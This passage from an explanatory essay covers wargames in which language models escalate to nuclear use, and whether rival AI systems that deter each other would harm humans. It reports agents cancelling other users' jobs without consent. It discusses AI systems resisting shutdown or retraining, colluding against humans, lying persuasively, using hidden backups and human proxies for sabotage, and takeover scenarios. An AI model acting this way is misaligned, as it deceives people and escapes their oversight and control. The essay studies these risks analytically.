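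In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate test with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced their intended move and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They moved simultaneously and had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced the chosen action with a more violent one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

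The table shows how often each model reached each of four levels of escalation. The tournament's design gave each model 14 appearances, counting both sides when it played itself.

| Model | Nuclear signals | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
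| **GPT-5.2** | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, when simulated accidents pushed its already extreme choices to the top of the scale.

Nuclear threats and strikes rarely made the other side back down. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions with an observable response. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of them, and after 18% of actions at or above the tactical threshold. The models at most became less violent, and none ever chose any of the eight available kinds of concession or surrender.

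Some of the results resemble the red-line model. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained, and its opponents attacked more freely because they expected this to continue. It lost all four of these games against other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons in every appearance, compared with 17% of its appearances without a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so they may not be the only reason for the difference.

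Deterrence depends above all on having something to lose, and the models had nothing real to lose in these games. They were also playing human leaders, so their choices may show how they predict such leaders would behave, not how they would protect their own goals. Every game also produced a winner, which may have made nuclear war look less like a shared disaster.

In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues published a much larger test of models' advice. They put 151 scenarios to eight models, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times, which produced 380,560 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Most of these answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also chose no escalation most often, in 58%.

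The two studies' results are closer than they look, because Payne's models had many chances to use a weapon. If a model had a 2% chance of using one on each turn, it would have about a 33% chance of doing so at least once in 20 turns. This is still well below Payne's figures, so the models, the rules or having an opponent who fights back probably also explain part of the difference.

The answers were also inconsistent. All five runs of the same escalation question gave the same answer only 43% of the time. An opponent might find it hard to predict how a model would respond to an attack if its response changes from run to run. The answers also varied with the country being advised, and seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

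League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran their own game between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute and concluded that nobody yet knows why AI players escalate. Possible reasons include the texts the models learned from, the roles they are given and the rules of the game. Matlin (2026), in *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, points out that in open-ended games a language model may also act as referee, deciding what happens after each move, so escalation can come from the referee as well as the players. Matlin thinks that these games are useful for exposing how models fail, but that no government should base its plans on one without a safety case that others can check.

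## Would rivalry between AI systems that deter one another harm humans?

A war between powerful AI systems would probably be terrible for humans, because the systems would attack power stations, factories and networks that people also depend on. Mutual deterrence might prevent such a war. But peace between the United States and the Soviet Union did little to protect people in Angola, where the two countries backed opposing sides in a civil war. AI systems that could not safely attack each other might likewise compete in ways that harm humans.

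The argument rests on four premises.

1. **Rivalry.** Several powerful AI systems have goals that they cannot all achieve, and none can get rid of the others.
2. **Deterrence.** Attacking another AI system directly would cost more than it was worth.
3. **Something to take.** Humans hold things that the systems could use, such as land, energy, computing power, votes, public institutions and labour.
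4. **No retaliation.** An AI system that harms humans does not provoke its rivals, and humans cannot hurt it enough to make it stop.

If all four are true, humans are the periphery, and the contest moves onto them.

Deterrence adds less to this argument than it seems to. An AI system that wanted a city's electricity would want it with or without a rival. Deterrence stops the system from taking electricity from its rival instead, but the rival remains a reason to hurry. A system that feared falling behind might not leave people the generous share that it could spare if it had no competitors.

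### Humans as a colonised people

Nobody seems to have applied the stability-instability paradox to AI rivals with humans as the third party, so doing so means extrapolating from the Cold War. The nearest published argument is about colonial empires. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, repeated it in a 2022 comment on *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait on AI Risk*. He observed that European states fought each other constantly yet divided up much of the world more or less peacefully. He wrote that a Native American who expected to benefit from Europe's balance of power by registering as a nation and signing treaties "would have been disastrously wrong". He expects AI systems to leave humans out of their deals in the same way, even while the systems fight each other.

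Kokotajlo was partly defending a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk. Yudkowsky argued that 20 superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with each other but not with humanity, because humans cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* suggests how they might cooperate without negotiating, just as two criminals who know each other well can give the police the same alibi without having agreed on it. AI systems might predict one another even better, but a human could not predict them and so could not take part.

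These writers describe AI rivals that make agreements at humans' expense, but they don't describe deterrence pushing the rivals' conflict onto humans. *The Silicon Conquistadors*, published by E-International Relations, also compares humanity to the Aztecs and the Māori just before they were conquered, but it treats AI as a single invader. Kokotajlo himself thinks it quite plausible that rival AI factions will never exist, because developers may train all the leading systems in similar ways and so give them similar goals.

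### How could the contest reach people?

Governments decide who may build datacenters and which AI system a ministry uses, so an AI system that cannot safely attack a rival can still try to persuade a parliament to ban it. Kokotajlo expects that at some fairly early point, the best way to win human support will be to lie persuasively. People could then lose much of their ability to govern themselves, even if no system used force.

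An AI system with few robots needs human proxies to carry out physical sabotage. It could pay them, or deceive them about whom they were working for. Its rival may be able to find these people but not the system's hidden backups, so retaliation would tend to fall on the proxies.

**Resources.** Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) warned in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* that conflict could arise over data centres, chip factories and raw materials. Rival AI systems might be able to acquire these legally. Suppose a region generates 100 units of electricity, and two AI systems use 10 each. If each doubles its use every year to keep up with the other, together they will use 80 after two years and want 160 after three. Unless the supply grows as fast, households will have to outbid the AI systems or go without.

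**Shared goods.** Rivals can also damage things that everyone uses. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss forms of sabotage that include attacking a datacenter's power supply, which could also cut power to a hospital on the same grid.

### Peace at human expense

Humans might do even worse if the AI systems cooperated. Two systems that have each committed to taking 65 units of a disputed 100 will have to fight unless they can find another 30. If humans hold 30 units and cannot defend them, the systems can take those and get 65 each without fighting. Settling a dispute at a third party's expense in this way is called compensation, and the European powers practised it when they divided Africa.

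Rivalry at least gives the weaker party a chance to play one side against the other, as Ethiopia did when it bought European rifles. If the AI systems had already agreed on how to divide what humans own, humans could not turn to one of them for help against another.

Whether AI systems could reach such agreements is uncertain. Some writers expect them to combine their goals into one, but *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* points out that AI systems may not have goals in a form that anyone can combine. Dividing property doesn't require combining goals, and the colonial powers managed it without trusting each other.

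### What simulated agents did with shared resources

No experiment has tested AI systems that deter one another with humans as a third party. But in *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested AI agents that work for different people and have to share something scarce. They ran up to five recent models in 77 scenarios, and compared a team of agents, each with its own user, to a single agent that served everybody.

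In one setting, researchers' agents shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers' agents competed to get software changes tested and accepted before a deadline. In a third, agents for urgent patients had to find them appointments at a fully booked clinic, and a booking counted as a success only if the displaced patient also got a new appointment. The table gives results for two of Anthropic's models when the agents in a team could message each other. The first two rows show the value of the work completed as a share of the best possible result, and the third shows the success rate.

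| What the agents shared | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing budget** | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| **Software queue** | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| **Clinic calendar** | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In a fourth setting, agents placed group food orders and booked trips. A single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as a team did.

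Some agents also took from other people. With the shared computing budget, the OpenAI and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. In the group orders, an agent overrode another person's request at least once in 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model.

These results bear on the displacement argument only indirectly. The agents had no means of deterring each other and no apparent wish to hurt anyone. People often lost out for mundane reasons, such as an agent placing an order before it had read a message. In the largest teams sharing the computing budget, only 10% of Sonnet 5 agents ever acted. Even the cancelled jobs fit the argument poorly, because runs with such interference usually produced more total value. The study does show that people can lose out when separate agents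 compete for a shared resource, even if every agent is working for somebody.

Simple remedies often worked. In the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate to 95.3%, above the single agent's. Adding a team leader greatly improved how well agents used the computing budget. But rivals that deter one another would have no common leader, and Paliskara and colleagues acknowledge that systems that arise on their own may not have one either.

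A closer test would let the agents punish each other in only half of the runs, and include people who could not punish anyone. If those people lost more when the agents could punish each other, that would be evidence that deterrence displaces conflict onto them.

### What if the AI systems work for people?

Nearly every AI system today works for somebody. If one system robbed the owner of another, the second system would have a reason to respond, and the fourth premise would be false for that owner. When Kokotajlo compared humans facing AI to horses facing humans, a sceptic made a similar point, replying that horses did not build humans and that humans did not start out each serving a particular horse.

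*All Watched Over* (2026) argues for spreading power over AI widely, so that nobody, including the AI itself, has a monopoly on intelligence. If everyone had a capable AI system on their side, few people would be left on the periphery.

But ownership may not spread that far. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo described a future in which one to five companies each run a million copies of one to three models, so that about ten minds decide almost everything. People with no claim on any of those minds would have no AI to protect them. AI systems loyal to the American and Chinese governments could deter each other and protect Americans and Chinese, yet still compete in other countries, as the superpowers did during the Cold War.

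Loyalty might also fade. Kokotajlo replied to the sceptic with a story about Atlantis, an island Europeans discover in 1500 but cannot invade because of its cliffs. They come instead as traders, servants and craftsmen, on terms the Atlanteans choose. Religious law forbids the Atlanteans to understand European technology, which represents humans being unable to keep up with AI. By 1800 the newcomers outnumber them a hundred to one and run the economy. Kokotajlo finds it implausible that the Atlanteans would still be in control. However, the story assumes that the newcomers keep interests of their own, which the sceptic doubts. Atlantis is a poor comparison if developers learn to give AI systems the goals they intend.

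Even obedient AI systems could leave most people worse off, without anyone planning it or attacking anyone. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments serve citizens partly because they need citizens' taxes, labour and military service, while companies need workers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions lose some of their reasons to look after people. Institutions that keep humans in charge for people's sake may fall behind competitors that do not.

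Their argument is easier to accept than the one about AI rivals because it requires neither AI systems with hostile goals nor mutual deterrence. Ordinary competition between companies could be enough. Deterrence might still speed up the process, because governments that dare not fight each other have to compete by other means, most obviously through economic growth and technology.

An AI system might also care about humans in general, not only about its owner. One strong system that did so could be enough to protect people from the others. But its rivals could then put pressure on it by threatening people, as Khrushchev put pressure on Washington by threatening West Berlin, which the United States had committed to defend.

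### Would they still need people?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) ask what could keep the peace between humans and AI systems whose goals differ from theirs. They argue that under present law the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. The owner of such a system has good reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the system, expecting this, has good reason to resist.

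One proposed remedy is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue, as corporations can. A single contract not to destroy each other would be worthless, because after a breach nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit. But courts could enforce many small trades, which together might eventually be worth far more than winning a conflict.

Such trade could continue even if AI systems became better than humans at everything. Salib and Goldstein compare an AI system to a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. An AI system short of computing power might likewise pay people to maintain its servers. People do not need advanced chips to live, so employing them would use little of the system's scarce computing power.

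AI systems need energy, and Salib and Goldstein admit that trade with humans breaks down if an AI system lacks it, because the system would gain more by seizing the power supply than by hiring people. They hope that a very capable system would end the shortage, perhaps by building fusion reactors. Rivalry makes this less likely, because two systems racing to outgrow each other could use new energy as fast as they produced it.

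Being needed also gives people little protection. King Leopold's agents in the Congo needed local labour, so they forced villagers to collect rubber. The human workers Salib and Goldstein describe would do better because they could refuse a bad offer and sue over a broken contract, but only if the AI systems obeyed the courts.

### Could one law protect everyone?

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law To Values* (2009) that people should care more about whether robots obey the law than about what robots value. He compared humanity's future to retiring abroad, where someone with few skills to sell can live well if the country respects property. He thought people could live comfortably on what they owned if robots used the same law with humans as among themselves.

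In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, Katja Grace explained how law might protect humans from AI systems that cared nothing for them. Law holds when a large group has committed itself in advance to side with whoever is under attack. To rob a minority, most of the powerful members would have to change sides together. Anyone who suggested it would risk punishment, and the members would have to wonder who would be robbed next. This doesn't require AI systems to be kind or humans to be strong, as long as enough of the powerful members uphold the law.

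The protection depends on how many strong parties there are. Grace notes that if three agents had as much power as everyone else combined, they could organize a takeover much more easily than millions of people could. Kokotajlo's world of ten minds is close to that situation. Mutual deterrence between two or three giant AI systems may therefore be stable for them but a poor basis for law.

Grace also worried about an obvious dividing line between humans and AI systems. If the AI systems robbed only humans, none of them would have much reason to fear being next. Grace therefore hoped for many different kinds of robots and human–robot combinations, with trade and friendship between them, and opposed separate laws for each group. Salib and Goldstein's proposal partly conflicts with this. They would deny AI systems the rights to reproduce, improve themselves and keep their affairs private, and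 would place special duties on them. Those rules might keep AI systems from becoming too powerful, but they would also make the division between humans and AI systems more obvious.

The Native American in Kokotajlo's example also trusted in law, but the European powers did not extend the rules they used with each other to the people they conquered. If AI systems learned to bind one another through code, they might have even less need for a law that included humans.

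### Would rivals compete for human support?

Rival AI systems might also treat humans well to win them as allies. Humans currently control the power stations, chip factories and courts, so an AI system with human supporters would have a large advantage. The superpowers' clients often used such rivalry to get weapons and money for their own plans. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), American intelligence agencies worry that an escaped AI system might ally itself with a foreign government for protection.

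Kokotajlo expects the advantage of having human allies to be temporary, because humans will contribute less as AI systems grow stronger, and protecting them will become a burden. In a war between AI systems, the side that did not have to worry about harming humans might have an advantage. He predicts that each faction will at first have human "patsies" and dispose of them once the conflict is over.

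In the early period, humans might obtain promises from the AI systems that would still hold once humans were no longer useful to them. But these promises would be as hard to believe as promises between states whose relative power is shifting.

### Who would answer for harm to humans?

*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues, more hopefully, that agents with conflicting goals overwhelmingly end up trading, avoiding conflict or ignoring each other. But this claim is about agents that are each powerful. It would apply to humans only if an AI system that harmed them could expect a serious response from humans or from someone stronger.

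The inequality for deterrence, p × C > G, can include both. Let G be what an AI system would gain by harming humans. Humans respond with probability p₁ and do damage C₁, while a stronger protector responds with probability p₂ and does damage C₂. The system has reason to hold back when

p₁C₁ + p₂C₂ > G.

Suppose an AI system would gain 10 units from harming humans. If humans have a 20% chance of doing 20 units of damage in return, the expected damage is only 4, so the system goes ahead. A protector with a 5% chance of doing 200 units of damage adds 10, for a total of 14, so the system holds back.

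Salib and Goldstein suggest ways for humans to strengthen their ability to deter AI systems. A global off-switch for AI would help even if it worked only some of the time. Humans could also build a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt AI systems much more than people. Salib and Goldstein compare this to a second-strike capability, but like Wohlstetter's bombers, it would invite an early attack if it were easy to destroy.

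A protector could be another AI system, or a government with AI systems. Either would face the question de Gaulle put to Kennedy, whether it would really risk its own destruction to defend someone else. The protector might make its promise more believable with a tripwire, by running its own computers in the same cities and on the same power grid as the people it protected. It would then be hard to attack them without also attacking the protector. But the promise would not stop the protector itself from harming them, as the Soviet Union did when it invaded its allies Hungary and Czechoslovakia.

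Small harms are the hardest to deter. Suppose an AI system takes the 10 units in a hundred steps worth 0.1 each, perhaps by buying a little more of the electricity supply or getting one more public office to rely on its advice. If the protector has a one in 10,000 chance of going to war over any one step, the AI system's expected loss per step is 0.0001 × 200 = 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 it gains, so every step is worth taking. Gradual disempowerment would consist largely of steps like these, many of them legal.

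Deterring minor violations by AI systems would require penalties small enough to use routinely. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI system with property and contracts has something modest to lose, so a court could fine it for a minor violation or bar it from certain kinds of business. The court would still need the power to collect the fine, and lawmakers would have to decide in advance which small losses of human control count as violations.
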